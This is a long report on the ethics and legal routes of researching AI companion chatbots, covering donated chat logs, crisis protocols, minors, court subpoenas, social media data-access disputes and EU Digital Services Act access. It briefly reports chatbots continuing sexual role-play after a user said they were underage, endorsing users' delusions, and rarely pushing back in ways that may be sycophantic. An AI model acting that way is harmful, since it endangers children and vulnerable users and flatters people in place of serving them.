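People who donate their chat logs can consent only for themselves, but the logs may describe a sister's abortion or a colleague's drinking. In the United States, the sister or colleague may count as a human subject. In 1999 a father in Virginia opened a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent to his adult daughter. It asked about his health, including depression, and he complained that nobody had asked for his consent. Federal regulators suspended much of the university's research on people early the next year.

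The GDPR normally requires researchers to inform people whose data they obtain from someone else, but makes an exception for research where this would take disproportionate effort. That exception fits companion logs well. If a user wrote about his sister, for example, telling her would reveal both that he talks to a chatbot and what he wrote about her.

Removing names before analysis is a reasonable compromise, but doing it by hand is slow. At ten seconds a message, reading the 391,562 messages in the 19 logs would take about 1,090 hours. Software is faster but misses identifying details such as "my boss at the only bakery in town". The software should replace each name with a consistent label, such as "sister" or "friend 2", because deleting the names would remove evidence of whether the donor was losing touch with people.

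An intermediary can remove identifiers before the researchers see the logs, as the Human Line Project did for some of the 19 logs. This protects donors' privacy from the research team as well as from outsiders. But the team received no demographic information with those logs, and every question in its own survey was optional, so it knew the age and gender of only four participants. It therefore could not examine, for example, whether younger people's spirals developed differently.

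### Users in crisis

How a researcher can respond to a suicidal message depends mainly on how soon they read it. In a live interview, they can stop and offer help, but a message in a donated log may be a year old. By then, the person may have recovered or died, or may have recently written something worse.

In the eight-week persuasion experiment, the researchers ran the platform where the conversations took place, so they could build a system that alerted them instantly to sensitive or unsafe exchanges and allowed them to respond. A team collecting logs could scan each upload for suicidal messages and have a trained person read the recent ones the same day. If nobody will be checking, the team has to say so in the consent form, because a donor might otherwise treat the upload as a call for help.

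Automatic scanning will miss people and raise false alarms. Human readers rejected the "violent" label on nearly four in ten of the messages that Google's model had marked in the 19 logs. Moore and colleagues also warn that people may use euphemisms for suicide that software does not recognise. A police visit because of a false alarm could seriously frighten someone with delusions of persecution, so a clinician should read the surrounding conversation before anyone calls the authorities.

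Laws on warning potential victims vary. Many US states require therapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person, but most researchers are not therapists. An ethics board will usually want a rule anyway, so the team should write down in advance which messages will lead it to break confidentiality, and tell participants.

Following up with donors for their safety conflicts with anonymity, since a team cannot phone a donor whose name it never received. The intermediary could keep the contact details and follow up when the team alerts it. Moore and colleagues doubt that hotline numbers are enough for everyone, because many of their participants had repeated crises while using the chatbot.

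Crisis protocols also change the data. Participants who know that mentioning suicide may lead to a phone call are less likely to mention it, and those who receive help may recover because of it. A study should report how often it intervened so that readers can judge the effect. Researchers need protection too. Those who analysed the young people's posts scheduled breaks from the material.

### Teenagers and parental consent

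US rules normally require a parent's permission, as well as the child's agreement, for research with minors. If a teenager has kept an AI partner secret, asking a parent for permission reveals it. A parent who is part of the reason the teenager turned to a chatbot may also refuse.

Requiring parental permission protects teenage participants, but it also biases the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teenage users have been harmed. Half of the other 900 get permission, but only 20 of the harmed users dare to ask and are allowed to take part. The study will then find harm in 20 of 470 participants, or about 4%, when the true rate is 10%.

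A review board can waive parental permission if requiring it is not a reasonable way to protect the children, as in research on neglected or abused children, provided that something else protects them. A team could ask for a waiver for older teenagers and give each one access to an independent counsellor. It could instead interview adults about their teenage years, which avoids the need for parental permission, but their accounts would rely on memory and describe older versions of the apps.

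The rules on parental consent are oddly uneven. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to pick out posts that probably came from 13- to 17-year-olds, without their parents' permission. A questionnaire for the same teenagers would normally have required that permission, even though it would have let them decide what to reveal. When a study sets out to find minors' posts, the review board should consider the risk to them, even if it could legally exempt the study.

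Some researchers must also report child abuse. In some US states every adult has this duty, and in others it falls mainly on professions such as teaching and medicine. A chatbot's sexual messages to a 14-year-old may not be reportable, because no human abuser is involved, but the same log may mention a stepfather who hits her. Participants should know about this duty before they upload anything. Some will then share less about their families, so the study will have less evidence on whether abuse drives teenagers to AI companions.

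### Sexual content involving minors

Teenagers' logs are likely to contain sexual exchanges. Namvarpour and colleagues found a report of a chatbot continuing a sexual scene after the user said they were underage. A log of such an exchange may be both the strongest evidence of harm a study could obtain and the most dangerous to hold.

A log may include a sexual photograph that a teenager took of themselves. Possessing such a picture is a crime in the US, with no general exemption for research, so the upload tool should remove all images from the log before it leaves the donor's device. Laws on text differ more between countries. US child pornography law concerns images, although obscenity law can apply to writing. Canadian law can treat some written descriptions as child sexual abuse material, but it allows a defence for legitimate scientific purposes. A team needs legal advice for every country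 where it will store or read the logs.

A study could avoid holding the text of donated chats by having software on the donor's device count the sexual messages the chatbot sent after the user gave an age under 18, and upload only the total. No researcher would then possess the material, but nobody could check the count. On Character.AI, where adults often play characters, the software might mistake an adult playing a schoolgirl for a real child.

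### Fear of ridicule, and money

Many people who take part in these studies love their companions and do not see themselves as victims. They may still be ashamed, as some of the people Ma and colleagues approached were. Researchers should tell interviewees that reporters may mock the findings, since a promise of confidentiality does not prevent this. They can also let interviewees see their own quotations before publication. Some people will withdraw the most revealing ones, so the paper should state how many they removed.

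A donor may also change their mind about the relationship. Someone who shares a log while in love may be horrified by it after a break-up, and someone who shares it in anger may regret betraying a partner. A fixed period in which donors can withdraw without giving a reason would help in both cases. After that, the team may have published totals from which it cannot remove one person's data.

Payment can put pressure on people who need the money. Character.AI users could earn $20 for sharing their chat logs, which is enough to buy some people a week's food. Those who donated their logs were unhappier than those who declined, but this does not show that they donated for the money. US rules require researchers to minimise "undue influence", and review boards commonly judge payment by the time and trouble involved.

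The conditions of payment for chat logs matter as much as the amount. If researchers pay only for complete logs, a donor who deletes a message about their child loses the payment. Paying the same for heavily edited logs lets people delete what they want without losing money, although some may then upload almost nothing. Randomising the amount would help researchers correct for differences between people who donate and people who don't, but it needs an upper limit that an ethics board would accept for the poorest participant.

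### Court demands for logs

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that chat interfaces invite people to confide, but the conversations have nothing like the legal secrecy that covers a doctor or a lawyer. Google may keep human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years after the user deletes them. A consent form should therefore state that withdrawing a log from a study does not erase it elsewhere.

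US courts can order researchers to hand over relevant documents even when they are not part of a lawsuit, and academics have no general privilege like the one lawyers have. In 1998 Microsoft, which was defending an antitrust case, demanded interviews that two business professors had recorded with employees of its rival Netscape. An appeals court refused because the professors had promised confidentiality and Microsoft could question the employees itself. Boston College also recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, promising to keep them secret until the interviewees died. US courts made the college surrender some of the interviews after British police sought them for a murder investigation.

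If a user sues a chatbot company, the company already has that user's conversations with its product and can question the user under oath. By the reasoning in the Microsoft case, it would have a weak claim to the researchers' copy. It is more likely to seek interviews and survey answers. If a plaintiff had told a researcher that the chatbot helped with a divorce, for example, the company's lawyers would want the record of that interview. This could well happen, because some people in the companion studies are suing. Plaintiffs' lawyers might also want other people's logs, to show that the chatbot had behaved the same way before.

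The strongest protection in the United States is a certificate of confidentiality, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues automatically for the sensitive research it funds. Other teams can apply for one if their study concerns health. The certificate forbids researchers to disclose identifiable information in a lawsuit unless the participant consents. It does not override laws on reporting child abuse, and it does not protect the participant's own copy, which a court can order them to produce if they sue. A team that stores a duplicate in London cannot assume that a British court would respect an American certificate.

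Because a certificate has limits, researchers should also keep less data. They can store logs on a secure university server without internet access, keep the list of names separately, and destroy the list on a date set at the start. They cannot wait for a subpoena to destroy it, because destroying records after one arrives may be a crime. Once the list is gone, the team can no longer interview the same donors a year later to see whether they recovered, or warn them about a risk it finds in their logs.

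## Access by permission and the social media disputes

Social media researchers have argued with companies over data for years but have seldom been able to force them to share it. Some worked with whatever a company agreed to supply, and others collected the data themselves, usually with users' help and at the risk of a lawsuit. More recently, European law has given researchers a right to some company data. Researchers studying AI companions face the same choices, but the data they need is more private.

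### Data that a company agrees to supply

In April 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced Social Science One, an organisation that would pass Facebook data to academics. They designed it so that Facebook could neither choose the researchers nor approve their findings before publication. They expected the first dataset to take two months, but it took twenty.

Most of that time went on negotiations about privacy. King and Persily recall that Facebook sometimes read the GDPR and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as barring outsiders from analysing data about individuals, even with names removed. They disagreed, but conceded that it was Facebook that had paid a $5 billion fine. Near the end of 2019, the leaders of Social Science One complained in their *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* that scholars had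 so far received only a "light" dataset of little scientific value.

Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. It covered 38 million links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times, with counts of who had viewed, clicked and shared them. To stop anyone from picking out an individual, Facebook added random noise to the counts, using a variant of a standard called differential privacy. A noisy calculation $M$ meets the basic standard if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results $S$,

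$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, one person's data barely changes the odds of any result, but this requires more noise. If the noise typically moves a count by 100, it hardly matters for a link with 50,000 clicks, but it is larger than the whole count for a link with 60. King and Persily warned that small groups would no longer be visible. The same protection on a companion company's records would suit questions about how millions of people use the app, but it could hide a grave harm to a few dozen.

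In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data it had given misinformation researchers left out about half of its American users. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the data covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had been using the data for about two years. The problem could not be detected from the dataset alone, and Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published.

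The error had made the company look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, reran an earlier analysis on the corrected data, and the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. In a separate representative sample, the share was only 2.5%. Most of the exaggeration came from a known design choice, the exclusion of links that few people had shared publicly. People are more likely to publicly share the fake news links they see than other links, so this rule left fake news overrepresented in the data.

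Facebook, by then renamed Meta, also owned CrowdTangle, a free tool for following public posts. On March 14, 2024, Meta announced that the tool would close on August 14, less than three months before the US presidential election. Ortutay (2024) reports in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that dozens of groups asked Meta to wait until at least January, but it went ahead with the closure.

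According to Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes* (2024), Meta said it closed CrowdTangle because people had relied on it for misinformation research, although it was not designed to measure how many users saw a post. That criticism was fair for some of the research, but Meta could have added view counts. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application and shuts out most news organisations. In Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*, one advocate said researchers had reported fewer than 50 results for searches that used to produce hundreds.

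Twitter had withdrawn its free access for academics the year before (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers halfway through long studies lost their data source, even if they had a good relationship with the company.

### The 2020 election studies

In 2020, outside academics led by Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker began working with Meta staff to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram during the US election. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. For one of them, Meta switched a sample of consenting users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed over three months.

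The safeguards were unusually strong. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the conclusions. But Meta held all the data and supplied only certain kinds, as the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say* explains.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the independent observer of Meta's 2020 US election research project. He judged the work "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but did not think it should be a model for others. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes his phrase for the arrangement, "independence by permission". In his university's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner gave an example of Meta's influence. He said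 the company's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to get those papers done first.

Other researchers later found a more serious problem with the paper on the chronological feed. It did not report that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed during the experiment to limit harmful content around the election. These "break-glass" measures altered the feed that the paper used as its comparison.

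Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of posts in the ordinary feed are untrustworthy, compared with 4% in a chronological feed and 3% in the emergency feed. Researchers who ran an experiment during the emergency would find that switching to the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy posts by a third, although in normal times the same switch would have cut it by a fifth.

The academics replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm as it was during the study, and that their paper had warned that another algorithm might give different results. Meta pointed out that it had publicly announced emergency measures in 2020. Both points are true, and the measurements may well be correct. But readers needed to know about the changes to understand how Facebook normally affects people, and the paper was the obvious place to look. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*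 went further, arguing that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers produce findings that nobody else can replicate.

A study with a companion company would run the same risk. Because Character.AI constantly tests changes to its app, the version a control group used in March might not exist in April. A contract could require the company to keep a dated list of every change that reached participants and let the researchers publish it.

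### Collecting data without permission

New York University's Ad Observatory relied on Ad Observer, a browser extension that thousands of volunteers installed. The extension copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public library of political advertisements did not include this targeting information.

In October 2020 Facebook ordered the team to stop and delete its data, but the team refused. On August 3, 2021 Facebook disabled the personal accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and the Ad Library. Facebook cited privacy and its settlement with the FTC. Two days later an FTC official told the company in a letter that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the settlement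 had not required it to disable the accounts, but still said the extension broke its rules. It did not sue. Closing the researchers' accounts could not disable the extension, which ran in the volunteers' browsers.

Starting in March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, that recorded the posts Instagram showed them. In an early analysis, photographs of bare-chested men or of women in swimwear or underwear made up 21% of the monitored accounts' posts, but 30% of the posts volunteers saw from those accounts. Facebook called the research flawed. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and might also break the GDPR, and spoke of a "more formal engagement" if the matter wasn't resolved. AlgorithmWatch disputed the legal argument but could not risk a lawsuit, so it ended the project in July and deleted the data. Facebook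 later denied that it had meant to sue.

In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had accused it of leaving hate speech online. X said that the group had broken its terms of service by scraping posts, or collecting them with software. It also accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

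On March 25, 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had sought the money it lost when advertisers left, but those losses came from what the group published, not from the scraping. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief in which the institute and other civil liberties groups had argued against using contract claims this way. X appealed.

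The decision protects critics better than scrapers, because the judge did not find that researchers may ignore a platform's terms. Courts also differ on such cases. In August 2024 a Texas judge let X continue a suit against Media Matters, a press watchdog, over screenshots the group had taken with a test account. Even when a small organisation wins, it can spend more on the case than it did on the research.

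### A legal right to data

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). This EU law requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers data about society-wide risks. Of the total, €40 million was for obstructing researchers who wanted access to public posts.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasoning in January 2026, presenting it as proof of censorship. It describes in detail how a company can refuse researchers access without having a policy of refusing. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X had no process for assessing applications in the first five months and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. Three employees handled the requests part-time, and they would ask for more information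 on one point, then reject the application on another. Meanwhile, X was selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 or more a month.

The Commission decided that X could not charge researchers for this access, require them to belong to an institution or reject them for working outside the EU. It also ruled that X's terms could not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public posts. An independent researcher with a browser script and a data protection plan would therefore be in a much stronger position in Europe than AlgorithmWatch was in 2021, at least on the largest platforms.

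X's owner, Elon Musk, responded by closing the Commission's advertising account, although the Commission had stopped buying advertisements on X two years earlier, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case in September 2026.

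X nevertheless drew up a plan to comply. The Commission accepted a revised version in July 2026, under which X must provide free access, process applications faster and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the revised plan, and an outside audit will follow.

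It is too early to know whether researchers will get the data. Two weeks after the Commission's approval, Samuel (2026) wrote in *X's Data Access Remedies* that a project collecting researchers' correspondence with platforms had not recorded any applicant who got direct access from X.

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, got data faster by suing X for access to posts about the Hungarian election. It had lost an earlier case about the German election because the court thought it had waited too long, so this time it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. On February 17, 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide access without quotas until June 30. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the court let the group sue in Germany, where the group worked, instead of Ireland, where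 X has its European base and lawsuits are expensive. Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling. It also helped that the election made the case urgent, and a researcher studying slow harm to companion users might find urgency harder to show.

### What lasted

Companies found it hardest to shut down tools that users install themselves. Facebook closed the NYU researchers' accounts without stopping their extension, and AlgorithmWatch ended its project only after a legal threat. Such tools can also support experiments. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues used an extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days, without X's cooperation. Showing fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents made participants feel slightly warmer towards the other party. Stanford's Character.AI study used an extension to collect logs. A companion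 company that objects to such a study could close accounts or threaten legal action, as Facebook did, so a team should get legal advice before it recruits volunteers.

A second source of data was just as important. Giglietto needed one to find Facebook's error, and Allen and colleagues needed one to measure the effect of the 100-share rule. For *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026), Bekavac and Palmieri used automated accounts to record every post that Instagram and TikTok showed them during two elections, then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's tool excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts that published them had too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and a study of harm needs removed posts like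 these most.

Researchers could do this check on a companion company's data with test accounts or donated logs. If a company supplied 100,000 conversations for research, a few hundred users could donate their own copies of conversations from the same period. The company would need to explain why any that met the stated criteria were missing from its file.

Publication rights fixed in advance seem to have worked as intended. Facebook did not block papers under Social Science One, and the academics in the election studies kept control of their conclusions. But these rights protect only what researchers write about the data they have. Meta still influenced the order of the papers, and Facebook supplied data on only half of its US users. An agreement should also cover how the company selects the data, what happens if it ends the project early, and whether a new owner must honour the terms.

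These safeguards don't help if the company refuses access. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes meetings in which platforms were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers propose hypotheses for the platforms to test. Only a regulator or a court could penalize refusal. The FTC's letter removed Facebook's best excuse within two days but did not restore the accounts, because nothing obliged Facebook to let the researchers back in. X changed its terms only after the Commission had fined it and could impose further daily penalties.

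### The privacy objection

The companies have a serious argument, and they cite the Cambridge Analytica case to support it. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz and told them it was for academic research. About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook's rules then let an app collect information about its users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never seen the quiz. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The story broke in March 2018, and the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion the following year.

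For a company, the lesson is that an academic can misuse data and the company will face the consequences. An extension that copies someone's feed may also capture posts by friends who have not consented, a concern Facebook raised about AlgorithmWatch. TikTok made a related argument after the Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that TikTok and Meta were obstructing researchers. It said that looser safeguards under the DSA could conflict with the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied any breach.

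But Kogan got the data through a channel that Facebook had built and opened to thousands of app developers, and he did not scrape the site or break its terms to do so. The worst of the harm came from Facebook's rule about friends. The case therefore supports requiring consent, restricting copying and checking what researchers do with data, but it is a weak reason to prefer permission to independent study. X's privacy argument was also flawed because anyone could buy the data for $5,000 a month, so it was unlikely to be too sensitive for vetted researchers.

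The privacy objection is stronger for companion logs than for public posts. People have told chatbots about affairs, abuse and suicidal thoughts, and removing names will not always hide who they are. A company that refused to send whole conversations to a university could be acting responsibly. It could still let approved researchers run their analysis on its own servers and take away only totals, or ask users whether they want to take part. Character.AI's parent company would find it hard to refuse even these options on privacy grounds while it asks a court to let users' chats pass to a buyer without their consent.

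### What chatbot companies publish about distress and attachment

Chatbot companies now release some figures voluntarily. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

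No outsider could have produced these numbers, because surveys are too small to measure something so rare. OpenAI also published its definitions, so others can dispute them.

Small percentages are very sensitive to detection errors. Suppose 0.05% of users, or 400,000 people, really showed signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI's software caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 800,000 people by mistake and report 0.15%, three times the true figure. If the software instead missed half of the real cases and raised no false alarms, a reported 0.15% would mean a true figure of 0.30%. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and that its estimates might change significantly. Without a sample of the conversations, outsiders cannot tell whether the estimates are too high or too low. The figures also don't show what causes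 these signs.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. Outsiders can partly check such claims. When Moore and colleagues replayed harmed users' logs, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o. Their test and the models differed from OpenAI's, but the result makes a large improvement more believable.

Anthropic took a similar approach to its chatbot, Claude, in June 2025. Its software sorted about 4.5 million conversations without staff reading them, and classed 2.9% as emotional, meaning that people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. In the counselling and coaching conversations, Claude pushed back on users less than 10% of the time, mostly for safety reasons. Anthropic presented this as supportive, but it could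 also be a sign of sycophancy.

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues published an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations. A language model rated roughly one in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That is a small share of a very large number of conversations, and companies rarely volunteer findings of this kind. But the ratings measure only potential, so they do not show how many people ended up believing something false.

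Neither set of figures covers a companion app. Most people use Claude for work, and it is not open to children, so a rate of 0.5% on Claude does not rule out a rate of 50% on an app that sells AI romantic partners.

The choice of what to count matters as much as access. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% concerned games and role-play. In the logs that users donated to Karnam and colleagues, an average of 9.1% of a person's turns counted as companionship. Those donors were frequent users, but the studies also differed in method, since the first averaged over messages and the second over people. If one person sends 90 messages about code and another sends 10, of which five are to a companion, companionship makes up 5% of all messages but an average of 25% of each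 person's use. The average per person is usually more informative for studying harm to people, and only the donated logs allowed anyone outside OpenAI to calculate it.

### Joint studies with academics

OpenAI's most substantial collaboration on this subject was with the MIT Media Lab, and they published two linked studies in March 2025. In the first, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have either open-ended conversations or daily prompts on personal or impersonal subjects. At the end, people who had chosen to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

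The researchers randomised the voice and the subject but not the time spent, so the last finding is only a correlation. All participants used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without it. Average use was only about five minutes a day, far less than Character.AI's chief executive reported for that app.

In the second study, OpenAI's software searched more than three million real conversations for emotional cues, and the team surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group that a survey of average users could easily miss. The researchers published their classifiers (the instructions that told a language model what to look for), which other teams can apply to donated logs, but they could not publish the conversations.

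Compared with the Meta election studies, this collaboration was strong in some respects and weak in others. Another university could repeat the trial with its own volunteers, and the results were not especially favourable to OpenAI. But OpenAI staff co-authored both papers, only the company held the platform data, and no independent observer had a role like Wagner's. OpenAI could also decline to do a second round, and no law penalised it for stopping, just as none stopped Meta from closing CrowdTangle.

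Companies that sell companions have offered less access. Replika supplied the list from which Maples and colleagues recruited students for their study of loneliness and suicide. The Luddite, a website critical of the technology industry, accused the researchers of describing Replika inaccurately, omitting details relevant to selection bias and misrepresenting a conflict of interest. The researchers replied, and The Luddite rejected the reply. Whether or not the conflict-of-interest charge is fair, the study would have been more convincing if someone outside Replika could have checked how the company compiled the list and how those students differed from its other users.

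When Character.AI announced restrictions on under-18s in October 2025, it promised to establish and fund an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab. Character.AI's parent company was bankrupt within a year. Neither Character.AI nor Replika appears to have given independent academics a set of its users' conversations. The Stanford team that studied Character.AI had to pay users for copies of their conversations.

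## Laws that open company data

A company that shares data voluntarily can stop at any time, as Meta did when it closed CrowdTangle. In the EU, Article 40 of the DSA requires the largest online services to share data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

The data-access duty in the EU's Digital Services Act applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission has formally designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks (the Act's term for society-wide harms) or the steps companies take against them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list harm to minors and serious damage to people's physical and mental well-being among these risks, so a study of emotional dependence or self-harm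 could qualify.

### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company and do not need to work at a university. They have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask for no more than the research needs. If a company refuses, researchers can go to court or complain to a regulator or the Commission, though the Commission does not rule on individual cases. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues explain that the Berlin ruling against X treated access as a right that researchers hold themselves, so they do not have to wait for a regulator to act.

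Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see. Vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project, can request this data. They must also belong to a research organisation and promise to make their results publicly available free of charge. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* points out that researchers anywhere can qualify, as long as their research concerns risks in the EU.

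The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how researchers can request non-public data. Its examples of such data include users' engagement histories, the results of tests of new features, records of changes to moderation systems, and archives of moderated content. When members of r/CharacterAI complained of dull characters in 2024, outsiders had no test results or record of changes.

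The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish a catalogue of the data they hold. In a September 2026 keynote, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the catalogues so far as superficial (summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Researchers can request data that is missing from the catalogue, but they have to guess that it exists. The Act does not define "data", so researchers and companies may also disagree about what counts. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take the word to mean only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. That reading would leave out the text of a conversation.

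### The steps of an application

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator's guide for applicants, makes this a condition of applying.
2. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. For most of the designated services, that is Ireland. A home regulator gives an opinion, but the company's regulator decides.
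3. The deciding regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, and can extend this if it gives reasons.
4. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request". This sets the dates of access and the method, which may be a copy of the data or a secure system where researchers can analyse the data but not take it away.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
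6. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator does not have to take part.

If every stage takes the full time allowed, including 13 weeks of mediation, the researcher waits about 33 weeks. A company can also go to court. In its guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the law firm Matheson advises companies to appeal under Irish broadcasting law as soon as they receive a request if they think the researcher is not entitled to any data.

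The regulator can refuse an application that fails any of seven conditions. Five are requirements on funding, independence, data security, affiliation and free publication that also apply to vetted researchers. The other two require that the data and period requested be necessary and proportionate, and that the research concern systemic risks or companies' efforts to reduce them.

### Results since October 2025

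The portal opened at the end of October 2025. The first published account of an application, *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), describes a refusal. Goanta and Iamnitchi were part of a Dutch university team that applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the data was public but hard to retrieve, and some was internal, such as posts that users had reported.

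The Irish regulator refused the application on February 19, 2026, because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members worked at their universities, because the documents were not in a language the regulator accepts. It also had not said enough about its independence, data security, choice of data and plans for publication. The application failed even though two members had experience with Article 40 from a pilot exercise. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had written a grant application when they needed a legal one, and they recommend involving a university's lawyers and data protection officer from the start.

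Few other researchers have applied for data access. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for social media data. At the pace of those first seven months, the first-year total would be about 90. In a 2025 survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers had planned 602 applications for that year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next*. Germany's regulator received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

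Weller told her audience in mid-September 2026 that regulators had not approved any applications. Two weeks earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch says only that it made a request in the first week of the new rules, so Vermeulen and Lemoine probably meant a pending application. Nobody has yet seen how a company responds to a reasoned request. A team planning a companion study for 2027 would be unwise to depend on getting one.

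### Reddit, Discord and the companion apps

The platforms designated by July 2025 included neither Reddit nor Discord. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated Reddit and the games service Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine. They have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No more had been added by October 18, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, so Discord, Character.AI and Replika remained outside Article 40.

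Companion apps are unlikely to come under the data-access rule in the EU's Digital Services Act soon. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, while the higher user count in Character.AI's bankruptcy case was just over 20 million worldwide. The 85 apps that Muldoon and Mullally counted had only 68 million users between them worldwide.

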